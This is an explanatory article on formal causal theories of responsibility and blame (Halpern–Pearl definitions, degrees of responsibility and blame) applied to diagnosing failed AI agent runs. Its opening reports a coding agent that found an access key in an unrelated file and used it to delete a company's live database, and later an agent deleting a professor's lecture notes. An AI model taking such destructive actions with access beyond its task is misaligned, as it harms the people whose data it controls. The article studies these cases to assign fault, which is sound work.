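# Formal causal theories of responsibility and blame applied to AI agents

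## The problem of finding which action was at fault

Formal causal theories of responsibility and blame are mathematical definitions that turn everyday verdicts, such as "she caused the accident" or "he was only partly to blame", into conditions that people can check against a model of the situation. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over such verdicts. From around 2000, computer scientists began to state them in equations, so that people who agree on the equations and the definition must also agree on the verdict. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined when one event causes another, and Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) added degrees of responsibility and of blame. Their examples involve people, such as voters, doctors and children throwing rocks, but the mathematics doesn't require a human, and researchers now apply the same ideas to AI agents. These are programs,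 now usually built around a large language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and calling outside services.

When an AI agent's run ends badly, the agent or the people who train it must identify which of its actions was wrong. A run can contain dozens or even hundreds of steps. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a single early decision may ruin a run, and tracing such runs by hand is expensive and inconsistent.

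A widely reported accident shows how many actions can be candidates for fault. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a block of stored data, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used the key to send the command to the hosting company, Railway. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The backups were also deleted because they were stored so close to the main database, although Railway later restored the data.

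When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) quotes a version in which the agent added that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. Crane blamed "systemic failures" in how companies connect agents to live systems. Neither statement establishes which action was at fault. Language models readily apologize to people who are upset with them, and a list of broken rules does not show whether the data would have survived if the agent had followed any particular one. Answering that counterfactual question requires a model of which events depend on which others.

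### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that determine how each gets its value from the others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) introduces the idea with a forest fire. Three variables record whether lightning strikes, whether an arsonist drops a match, and whether the forest burns, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, fire = max(lightning, match). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, fire = min(lightning, match). Whatever drives the weather and the arsonist is represented by background variables, whose values are set outside the model and are called the context. If the model has no feedback loops, the context and the equations determine the value of every other variable.

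The equals sign in a structural equation works like assignment in a programming language, setting the variable on the left to the value on the right and never the reverse. Lightning sets the fire variable to 1, but a fire started by a volcano does not cause lightning. This one-way reading makes interventions possible. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged. A counterfactual is then a claim about the solution of the altered equations in the same context. Suppose lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would start the fire. If the match variable is set to 0, the fire variable is still 1, so the forest would have burned without the arsonist.

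The definitions of cause use equations that already contain causal information, which can look circular. Halpern replies that the equations express only the effects of interventions, on which people mostly agree. The definitions are meant to answer the further question of which event caused a particular outcome, such as a fire.

A harder problem is that every verdict depends on the model used. If the model has no variable for oxygen, or treats oxygen as part of the background, oxygen cannot be a cause of a fire, though on Mount Everest one might want it to be. Two very similar models can give opposite verdicts on the same event, and the theory does not determine which one to use. Halpern considers this an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better, where he thinks it belongs. That is reasonable in a courtroom, where two sides argue over the model, but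 less reassuring when an agent has to model its own run and nobody else is there to dispute the model.

These models are used for claims about general tendencies, such as "smoking causes cancer", and claims about actual causes, such as "this man's tumour came from thirty years of smoking". An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. *Type and Token Causality*, an online essay, connects general claims with prediction and actual causation with looking back, and warns that reasoning from the general to the particular can go wrong. For example, an agent's developers might know from thousands of runs that deleting files without checking raises the rate of failure, but still not know whether an unchecked deletion caused a particular failure.

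### The but-for test

The oldest and simplest test of actual causation is the but-for test: an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply it in a structural causal model, one keeps the context fixed, sets the action to "not done" by intervention, and solves the equations to see whether the outcome still occurs. David Hume gave a version of the test in 1748, and Halpern calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in accident and injury law. *The Causation Canon* (Sperino, 2023) describes how the US Supreme Court, in decisions from 2013 on, came to assume that any causal wording in a statute requires but-for cause. The UK Supreme Court was less strict in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), where it accepted that something can be a cause without having been necessary for the outcome.

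That latitude is needed because the but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, where several causes occur together and each is enough for the outcome. In the forest fire example, lightning and a match are each sufficient. The forest would have burned without either one, so under the but-for test neither caused the fire. Overdetermination is also common in elections. Chockler and Halpern imagine a candidate who wins 11–0. If any one voter had switched, the candidate would still have won 10–1, so under the test no single vote caused the victory.

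One might call the cause diffuse in cases of overdetermination, but not in cases of preemption, where one cause brings about an outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. In the standard example, which both papers take from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was also perfect, so the bottle would have broken a moment later without her. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, although everyone would say that she broke the bottle.

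### The file-deletion example

The same structure can arise in an agent's work, and a small invented case is enough to compare the definitions with numbers. An agent is tidying a server. Five variables describe what happens:

- D = 1 if the agent deletes a set of files.
- J = 1 if the server has a nightly purge job on its schedule.
- B = 1 if a backup exists.
- P = 1 if the purge job destroys the files. It can purge only files that still exist, so P = J and not D.
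- L = 1 if the owner loses the files for good: L = (D or P) and not B.

The actual context fixes D = 1 (the agent deletes the files), J = 1 (the job is on the schedule) and B = 0 (there is no backup). When the job runs that night, there is nothing left to purge, so P = 0. The files are gone, so L = 1.

The but-for test sets D to 0 and leaves J and B as they were. The files are then still there at night, so P = 1. Nothing can restore them, so L = (0 or 1) and not 0 = 1. The owner loses the files either way, so under the but-for test the deletion did not cause the loss and the agent is not at fault.

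The but-for test also rules out the purge job as a cause, because the agent's deletion still destroys the files when J = 0. Only the missing backup passes, because setting B to 1 changes L to 0. The test therefore attributes the loss entirely to whoever forgot the backup, and not at all to the agent that deleted the files. Testing D and J as a pair would count the agent's deletion as a cause, since setting both to 0 saves the files, but it would treat the purge job, which destroyed nothing, the same way. The Halpern–Pearl definition instead repeats the but-for comparison with other variables changed, for instance with the purge job switched off, and restricts which changes are allowed.

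Before acting, the agent did not know what the context was. It gave "no backup" a probability of 0.1 and "job scheduled" a probability of 0.5, independently of each other. That leaves four situations:

| Backup? | Purge job? | Agent's probability | If it deletes | If it leaves the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes (the actual case) | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | Lost | Lost |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | Lost | Safe |
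| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Safe | Safe |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Safe | Safe |

The loss depends on the deletion only in the second row. Yet in the top two rows the agent takes the same action with the same beliefs, and the owner ends up in the same position. The agent's guilt under the but-for test differs between these rows because of a schedule the agent had not looked at.

The example also shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of variables. An investigator who reads only the agent's log will see a deletion and a loss. The purge job never touched the files, so it may well have left no trace there. Without J and P, the model reduces to L = D and not B. Under the but-for test, the agent's deletion is then a cause, which is a more sensible verdict than the fuller model gave, though the investigator reached it by luck.

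Current work on failed agent runs uses this test. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the "decisive failure step" as the earliest step at which replacing the action with the ideal one turns failure into success, when the run before that step is kept fixed and the rest is simulated afresh. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adopts nearly the same definition and notes that the visible symptom may come later than the error. In the example of the deleted files, no step qualifies if the ideal action was to leave the files alone, because correcting the deletion saves nothing, but the deletion step does qualify if the ideal action was to copy them somewhere first. The answer therefore depends on which action replaces the original, and the phrase "without it" doesn't specify that.

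### Rewards and credit

People who train agents call this problem credit assignment. An agent's policy is the rule, in practice a neural network, that gives the probability of each possible action based on what the agent has observed so far. A trajectory is the record of one run's observations, actions and final result. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the policy to generate many trajectories, scores each with a reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions from high-scoring runs become more likely. For long tasks, the reward often comes only at the end, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Credit assignment means deciding which actions in the trajectory deserve that reward or penalty.

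Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, does little to identify which action was at fault. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works with rewards of 0 and 1. The developer samples a group of runs at the same task and gives every action in a run the same credit, which is that run's reward minus the group's average. If three runs out of four succeed, the average is 0.75, so every action in the failed run gets −0.75, including the careful ones, and every action in the other runs gets +0.25. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical agent runs at 10 to over 100 turns, so one bad command at turn 3 can bring the same penalty on dozens of sound ones. The method can also reward bad actions, which matters as much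 for the file-deletion example. The agent estimates that a backup exists nine times in ten, so a careless deletion will usually end in success. When it does and another run in the group fails, training will make careless deletion more likely.

More data of the same kind need not help. Zhang proves with a small example that text logs can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. A hidden fact is true half the time, and the agent acts exactly when it is true. The log shows the same history before each decision, and every run succeeds. In one possible world, holding back when the fact was true would have led to failure, and acting when it was false would have done no harm, so acting raises the chance of success by 1/2 on average. In another, acting when the fact was false would have led to failure and holding back never would, so acting lowers the chance of success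 by 1/2 on average. The two worlds produce identical logs. To tell them apart, one must restore the hidden state and try the other action, or use knowledge of how the system works, which a structural causal model supplies.

### Four questions inside "fault"

The question of which action was at fault combines several questions that the formal theories treat separately. One is whether the action caused the outcome. This is a yes-or-no question, and the but-for test is one attempt to answer it.

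An action can be more or less decisive. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, each vote for the winner is a cause of the victory under the Halpern–Pearl definition, whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5. But it seems wrong to hold each of these voters equally responsible in both cases, because every vote for the winner was needed at 6–5, while at 11–0 five others would have had to switch sides before any single vote mattered.

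What the agent could have known is also a separate matter. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug and the patient dies of a side effect. The doctor's action caused the death and may have been fully decisive, but blame may be out of place if the doctor had no idea of the danger. Chockler and Halpern add that legal judgments often depend on what the doctor *should* have known. This matters for the agent in the file-deletion example, which could presumably have looked for a backup before relying on one.

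Finally, someone has to judge whether the outcome was bad, because the causal definitions apply in the same way to any outcome, whether an election victory or a patient's death. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that an AI agent used by William Baude of the University of Chicago had deleted a year of lecture notes and then apologised for its "own carelessness". The files turned up in Dropbox. In the terms of the example, B was 1, so there was no lasting loss and the deletion caused only some alarm. The causal verdict does not settle whether the agent still acted wrongly. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions deliberately ignore intentions and the other actions open to the agent. They write that President Truman was certainly in part responsible and to blame for the deaths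 at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether his decision was morally reprehensible would also require considering what else he could have done and what would have come of it.

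## The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause

Suzy's throw and the agent's deletion both fail the but-for test because a backup would have produced the outcome without them. Halpern and Pearl therefore run the test under a contingency, a setting of other variables. Under the contingency that Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, so the outcome depends on her throw. But contingencies need limits, because removing Suzy's throw would make Billy's throw a cause by the same reasoning. Most of the definition, and nearly all of its later revision, concerns which contingencies to allow.

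The definition has three versions. Halpern and Pearl published the original version in 2001 and an updated version in the journal article *Causes and Explanations* (2005). *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposed a modified version that is simpler than both.

### The three conditions

Take an event X = x, meaning that the variable X has the value x, and an outcome. X may also stand for several variables at once. In the original version, X = x is an actual cause of the outcome, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold:

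- AC1: The event and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a way to divide the model's variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are other values x′ for X and w for W, such that (a) with X set to x′ and W to w, the outcome does not happen; and (b) with X set to x and W to w, the outcome does happen, even if one also resets any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
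- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2(a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w, where w need not be what actually happened. AC2(b) guards against contingencies that interfere with the process under investigation. Informally, Z contains the chain of events that leads from X to the outcome, and W contains everything else. The contingency may change the values of the variables in W, but X must still be enough for the outcome when the variables in Z have their actual values.

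The modified version keeps AC1 and AC3 and has a shorter second condition:

- AC2, modified: There is a set W of variables and another value x′ for X such that, with X set to x′ and every variable in W held at its actual value, the outcome does not happen.

Other variables may now be held fixed only at their actual values. This makes part (b) unnecessary, because setting X and W to their actual values changes nothing in the model, so the outcome still happens. If W is empty, the condition is just the but-for test, so a single event that passes that test is a cause under all three versions.

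Halpern made the change because people who blame Suzy rather than Billy point to the fact that her rock actually hit the bottle and his didn't. The original version, which allows a wider range of contingencies, also produces some strange verdicts. Suppose a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for the loser did not cause the victory. But if we add a third candidate for whom nobody votes, the original version counts them as causes. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the newcomer, the winner would lead by 9 to 8, and one of the loser's supporters could then create a tie by also switching to the newcomer. The modified version doesn't allow those eight votes to be changed, so the losing voters are not causes.

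The stricter rule has a drawback in cases of overdetermination. When lightning and a match are each enough to burn the forest, the original version counts both as causes, since one may remove the match to test the lightning. Under the modified version, one can only hold the match at its actual value, and then the forest burns with or without lightning. Neither event alone is therefore a cause, but the two together are, because changing both saves the forest. Halpern calls each event "part of a cause" and suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. He also proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two.

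### Two models of the broken bottle

The simplest model of the rock-throwing story has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = ST or BT. Suzy and Billy have symmetric roles in this model, so no definition could treat them differently. Under the original version, both throws are causes, and under the modified version, each is part of a cause. Those results would be sensible if both rocks had hit the bottle at the same time, but the model is too coarse to distinguish that case from the one in which Suzy's rock arrives first.

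Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Both children throw, so ST = BT = SH = BS = 1 and BH = 0. Under the modified version, Suzy's throw is a cause because if we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. Billy's throw is not a cause because if we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle breaks, whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

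The original version gives the same answers for different reasons. Suzy's throw counts as a cause under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw. The corresponding contingency for Billy's throw, in which Suzy doesn't throw, satisfies AC2(a) but fails AC2(b), because nothing hits the bottle when ST is 0, BT is 1 and BH is reset to its actual value of 0.

### The deleted files

In the file-deletion example, P (the purge job destroys the files) plays the role that BH plays for Billy's rock. The purge job destroyed nothing, so we hold P at its actual value of 0 and set D to 0. There is still no backup, so L = (0 or 0) and not 0 = 0. The owner then keeps the files, so the agent's deletion is an actual cause of the loss.

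The purge job is not a cause, because setting J to 0 leaves D at 1 and the files are lost no matter which variables are frozen. The missing backup is still a cause, as it was under the but-for test. The definition attributes the loss to both the deletion and the missing backup, as most investigators would. Whether the agent's deletion counts as a cause also no longer depends on a schedule the agent hadn't looked at. The deletion is a but-for cause if there is no purge job, and it is still a cause if there is one, because P was 0.

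Without P, the model is as coarse as the three-variable model of the rocks. The loss equation becomes L = (D or J) and not B, and the purge job appears to be as much a cause of the loss as the agent.

| Event | But-for test | Original and modified versions, with P | Original version, without P | Modified version, without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes files (D = 1) | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
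| Purge job on schedule (J = 1) | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| No backup (B = 0) | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

An investigator who knows only that the job was scheduled can't get the right answer from any version of the definition. Someone also has to find out whether the job destroyed anything, for example by checking its log.

### Dependence on the choice of variables

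Halpern and Pearl also identify Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, as the cause in a model with no variable for whose rock hits. This answers the objection that including BH, "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle", already assumes who broke it. The model's variables record only whether something hits the bottle at each moment and whether the bottle is broken by then. Something hits an intact bottle if someone throws at that moment and the bottle was not broken the moment before. Halpern and Pearl also compare an extra variable like BH to evidence in court. To show that one gunman's bullet killed the victim and another's did not, a prosecutor needs some fact that would have been different if the other bullet had been the fatal one, such as the side on which the bullet entered.

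A railway example poses a harder problem, because the verdict depends on the choice of variables. An engineer flips a switch, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives anyway. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. If there are two variables, "train on the left track" and "train on the right track", flipping the switch did cause the arrival under every version of the definition. This is because, if the first variable is held at 0 and the switch is not flipped, the train is on neither track and never arrives. Halpern and Pearl accept both verdicts because they think the second model describes a different situation, in which each track is a separate mechanism that could fail on its own.

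That position is consistent, but the same thing happens to the train in both models. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that the choice of model is "a subjective one", which the modeller has to defend. They apply this to omissions, where the list of possible causes would otherwise be endless. Billy promises to water Suzy's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. Vladimir Putin didn't water it either. A modeller can leave out the possibility of Putin watering it because that is far-fetched, but would find it harder to justify leaving out Suzy's sister, who has a key to the house.

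### The loader

A case from Mark Hopkins and Pearl led to the first revision. A prisoner dies if a loader loads the first gunman's gun and that gunman shoots, or if a second gunman loads and fires his own. In fact, the loader loads the gun, but only the second gunman shoots. The loader plainly didn't cause the death, but the original definition counts his loading as a cause because the death depends on it in the contingency where the first gunman shoots and the second doesn't.

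The updated version blocks this by strengthening AC2(b) to require that the outcome still occur even when only some of the changes in W are made. If the second gunman's shot is removed but the first gunman still doesn't shoot, the prisoner lives, so the contingency is inadmissible. The modified version excludes the case more directly, because it doesn't allow the first gunman's action to be changed to shooting when testing whether the loader was a cause.

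*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) shows that the problem returns if the second gunman fires only when the first does not. The loader's action and what happened to the gun he loaded are unchanged. If the loader had not loaded the gun and the first gunman had shot, the gun would have been empty, the second gunman would have held his fire, and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone saves the prisoner, because if only the loading changes, the second gunman still fires, and if only the first gunman's choice changes, the loaded gun kills the prisoner. The loading is therefore part of a cause under the modified version of the definition.

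Halpern could reply that being part of a cause is not the same as being a cause. But the lightning that struck the doubly ignited forest is also only part of a cause, and most people do want to count it. If parts of causes count, so does the loader, and if they don't, the fire has no single cause. Beckers concludes that responsibility needs a different definition of causation, and proposes one based on necessary elements of sufficient sets of conditions. His variant of the example has a structure that is common in software, where a fallback often runs only when the first component doesn't.

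### Antidotes and normality

Another family of cases is called "bogus prevention". An assassin has poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Under the original and updated versions, the antidote caused the survival, because the victim would have needed it if the assassin had used the poison. The modified version doesn't allow that contingency, so the antidote alone is not a cause, though the antidote and the assassin's restraint together form one.

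In another variant, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Intuitively, the bodyguard saved nobody, since there would have been no poison without the antidote. Yet all three versions of the definition make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim would die if the poison were held at its actual value and the antidote were removed.

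No adjustment of AC2 can fix this without causing damage elsewhere, and a comparison shows why. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a version of the rock story in which Billy waits in the wings and throws only if Suzy doesn't:

- Rocks: BT = 1 − ST, and the bottle breaks if ST = 1 or BT = 1.
- Coffee: "no poison" = 1 − "antidote", and the victim survives if "antidote" = 1 or "no poison" = 1.

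Apart from the names, the equations and the actual values are identical. A definition that uses only these must classify Suzy and the bodyguard the same way, although almost everyone would call only Suzy a cause. Halpern (2008) had already concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that there must be more to causality than the structural equations.

Halpern added normality, a ranking of possible worlds by how typical or expected they are. In the version he later developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a contingency counts only if the world it leads to is at least as normal as the actual one. A world in which the assassin goes against his own plan and poisons coffee that contains no antidote is abnormal, so the bodyguard is no longer a cause. A world in which neither child throws a rock is normal, so Suzy is still a cause.

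The ranking is an extra input, however, and the file-deletion example shows that the verdict can depend on it. With the job on the schedule and no backup, that example has the same equations: P = 1 − D, and the owner loses the files if D = 1 or P = 1. In the test world, the agent leaves the files alone and the purge job doesn't touch them. How normal this world is depends on how it is described. It seems normal if the description is just that the files stay where they are. But a scheduled job that finds its files and does nothing has malfunctioned, and on that description the world is less normal than the actual one, so the deletion stops being a cause under the modified version. The original version can avoid the difficulty by taking the job off the schedule, which gives an ordinary server. Chockler and Halpern noticed a similar tension in the finer model of the rocks, where holding BH at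 0 means that Billy throws and misses, although his aim is perfect in the story.

### Whether there can be one right definition

Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful. His more recent work broadens the definition rather than defending its details. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) reduces it to the idea that A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B conditional on some fact C that is actually true. In the broken-bottle case, C is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Any theory of counterfactuals can supply the conditional, so the definition does not require structural equations.

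Holding some variables at their actual values lets us examine one causal path at a time, so it is more than a device for getting the right answer in the Suzy example. Suppose gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through a prejudice about which applicants are reliable enough to repay. To isolate the effect through salary, we change gender but hold perceived reliability at its actual value.

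The broader definition covers causes that the older one cannot express, including disjunctions ("A or B happened") and beliefs, as in the claim that Alice would take a vaccine if she were brought to believe it worked. Halpern and Pass prove that it coincides with the modified version when causes and conditions are limited to lists of variables and their values. It therefore gives the same results as before for the loader and bodyguard examples in those models, and doesn't settle the earlier disputes.

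Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, doubt that the existing approach can produce *the* definition. They review the three Halpern–Pearl versions and one by Beckers, and find that all four assume that the real and imagined worlds share background conditions and that the structural equations connect what one observes with what would happen under an intervention. Where either assumption fails, the definitions lose their justification. The paper also describes a mismatch between the question "What was the cause?", which is about an observed situation, and the definitions, which test whether the outcome would have survived an intervention. The authors argue that observations alone don't, in general, determine the answer, and they leave the search for better assumptions to future work. They note that others prefer several concepts of actual cause to one.

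They give the example of a revision class that slightly improves exam results. If students hear in advance that they will pass whatever happens, none of them attends, so the result also affects attendance, and no structural causal model fits such a loop. Halpern and Pearl's partial answer is to index the variables by time, so that a promise made before the class is a different event from the mark awarded after it. Both assumptions are reasonable for a file server whose purge job follows fixed rules, but they are harder to justify when the other parts of the system are agents that react to one another.

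### The cost of finding causes

Even with an agreed model, someone has to search for a suitable contingency. The file-deletion example has three variables besides the deletion and the loss, so the modified version leaves only 2³ = 8 sets of variables to try freezing. The original version lets each variable be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations before one checks AC2(b). With 20 such variables, the counts are about a million for the modified version and 3.5 billion for the original. With 100, the modified version alone has about 10³⁰ sets.

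Complexity theory describes how hard such problems are in the worst case. A problem is in the class NP if one can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. The class Σ₂ᴾ is one level higher. At that level, checking a proposed contingency can require another hard search through all the ways of resetting variables that AC2(b) covers.

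| Version | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Is this event a cause? Two-valued variables | NP-complete |
| Original | Is this event a cause? Any variables | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated | Is this event, or set of events, a cause? | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | Is this single event a cause? | NP-complete |
| Modified | Is this event, or set of events, a cause? | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the two results for the original version. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) proved the result for the updated version in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, and introduced the D classes to state it. These classes combine two tasks: finding a contingency that works and showing that no smaller set of events has one. The second task is unnecessary under the original version because a cause is always a single event. Halpern proved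 the results for the modified version, which is easier because it doesn't require checking AC2(b).

Degrees of responsibility, which depend on the fewest changes that make an action decisive, are somewhat harder to compute. For the original version with two-valued variables, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman (2003) showed in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* that the problem is complete for the class of polynomial-time computations that query an NP solver a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the input size. The number of queries is logarithmic because a binary search can find the fewest changes, first testing whether changing half the variables is enough, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on. For variables with any number of values, Chockler and Halpern found the same result with a Σ₂ᴾ solver in place of the NP solver.

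This complexity is not an obstacle for a model with a dozen variables. For one with hundreds, such as a detailed model of a long agent run, NP-completeness means that no method is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time on every model unless P = NP. Still, a method may not have to try every set, and particular models can be much easier than the worst case. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the modified version of the definition and limits the search by specifying which variables are candidate causes and which can be held fixed.

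Checking for causes is easy in some models because of their structure. Engineers use fault trees to trace how component failures combine into the failure of a whole system, and *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies all three versions of the definition to them. If a tree contains only "and" and "or", repairing a component can only prevent other failures, never start one, so holding other variables at their actual values never helps to save the system. In such a tree, the modified version reduces to the but-for test for a single event, which takes one pass through the equations. But preemption requires a "not", as in P = J and not D, so this shortcut is unavailable in the cases for which Halpern and Pearl devised the definition.

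## Responsibility as closeness to being decisive

Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, every vote for the winner is a cause, whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5. To distinguish the two cases, Chockler and Halpern count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. The fewer changes it takes, the more responsible the action is for the outcome.

### Degree of responsibility

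The condition AC2 determines which contingencies are admissible. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables that any admissible contingency changes from their actual values. If no contingency is admissible, the action is not a cause and its degree of responsibility is 0.

In the 11–0 election, a voter becomes decisive if five of the others switch to the loser, which makes the result 6–5. Four switches would not be enough, because a candidate who leads 7–4 can lose one more vote and still win. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. At 1001–0, the degree is 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has a degree of 0.

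These numbers add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Several people can each be fully responsible for the same result.

The formula depends on the original version of the definition. The modified version only holds other variables at their actual values, so k would always be 0. One could instead count the members of the smallest joint cause. In an 11–0 vote, six voters would have to switch together to change the result, so each again has responsibility 1/6.

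In engineering, the measure has a clear meaning as an indicator of redundancy. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes its use in model checking, which means automatically checking that a hardware or software design meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires a grant to follow every request, and in one run three grants follow a single request. Removing any one grant makes no difference, so none of them passes a but-for test. But each would matter if the other two were missing, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Chockler and Halpern interpret such a value as fault tolerance. Here the system can survive two failures at once, whereas a component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure.

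The same dilution is harder to defend as a measure of guilt. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that in American tort law, which covers civil wrongs, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because somebody else also caused the injury. If Billy has no money, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. If it had taken both rocks to break the bottle, each child would have a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

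### What counts as one change

The degree of responsibility depends on the choice of model even more than the verdict on causation does. In the coarse model of the broken bottle, which includes only who throws and whether the bottle breaks, Suzy's throw becomes decisive if Billy doesn't throw. That is one change, so her degree is 1/2. The finer model also includes whose rock hits. In this model, Suzy's throw is decisive when "Billy's rock hits" is held at its actual value of 0. That requires no changes, so her degree is 1.

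Chockler and Halpern also allow the modeller to rule out that contingency, because it requires Billy to miss although his aim is perfect. The nearest remaining contingency is the one in which Billy doesn't throw, so Suzy's degree of responsibility falls back to 1/2, even though the children and the bottle do the same things in all three calculations.

Merging variables has a similar effect. If a single variable records how the other ten people voted in the 11–0 election, one change to that variable can switch five votes, so the remaining voter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

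Halpern describes a related problem with block votes. One voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both support the winner. The smaller voter is not a cause of the victory if they cannot split their blocks. If they can, the larger voter could split 4–4, which would make the smaller voter decisive. This takes one change, so the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had 1,000. Halpern suggests counting how many of the larger voter's possible changes make the smaller voter decisive, which gives 3/8 in the original case and 1/1,000 in the extreme one.

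Another remedy is to weight the variables. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but this looks like a slip. The porch would have held if either person had stayed away, so under their definition both have a degree of 1. Their weighted formula divides the weight of a person's own variable by that weight plus the weights of the other variables that must change. No other variable has to change here, so the formula also gives 1 for both. The two degrees would differ only if either load alone could break the porch. With a limit of 99 pounds, for example, they would be 0.9 and 0.1.

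Halpern calls the measure 1/(k + 1) "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2ᵏ as an alternative, which would reduce each voter's degree of responsibility in an 11–0 vote from 1/6 to 1/32. The causal model gives no reason to prefer either formula, but both rank actions in the same order, so comparisons between actions within one model are more dependable than the numbers themselves.

### Degree of blame

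The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. To judge an agent that acted under uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern use its epistemic state, which is the set of situations it considered possible before acting and the probability it assigned to each. A situation combines a causal model with a context, so a doctor can be unsure about how the world works, such as whether a drug has side effects, or about the facts, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure.

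The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility the agent should expect, given those probabilities. For each situation, one supposes that the agent takes the action, works out its degree of responsibility for the outcome, and multiplies this by the probability of the situation. The sum is the degree of blame:

blame = Σ Pr(situation) × responsibility in that situation

Suppose Suzy considers four situations equally likely. Her degree of responsibility is 0 if the bottle is already broken, 1/2 if both rocks hit together, 1 if hers hits first, and 1 if Billy does not throw. Her degree of blame is the average, (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8. If the modeller rules out the world in which Billy throws accurately and misses, her responsibility when her rock hits first drops to 1/2, which lowers her blame to 1/2.

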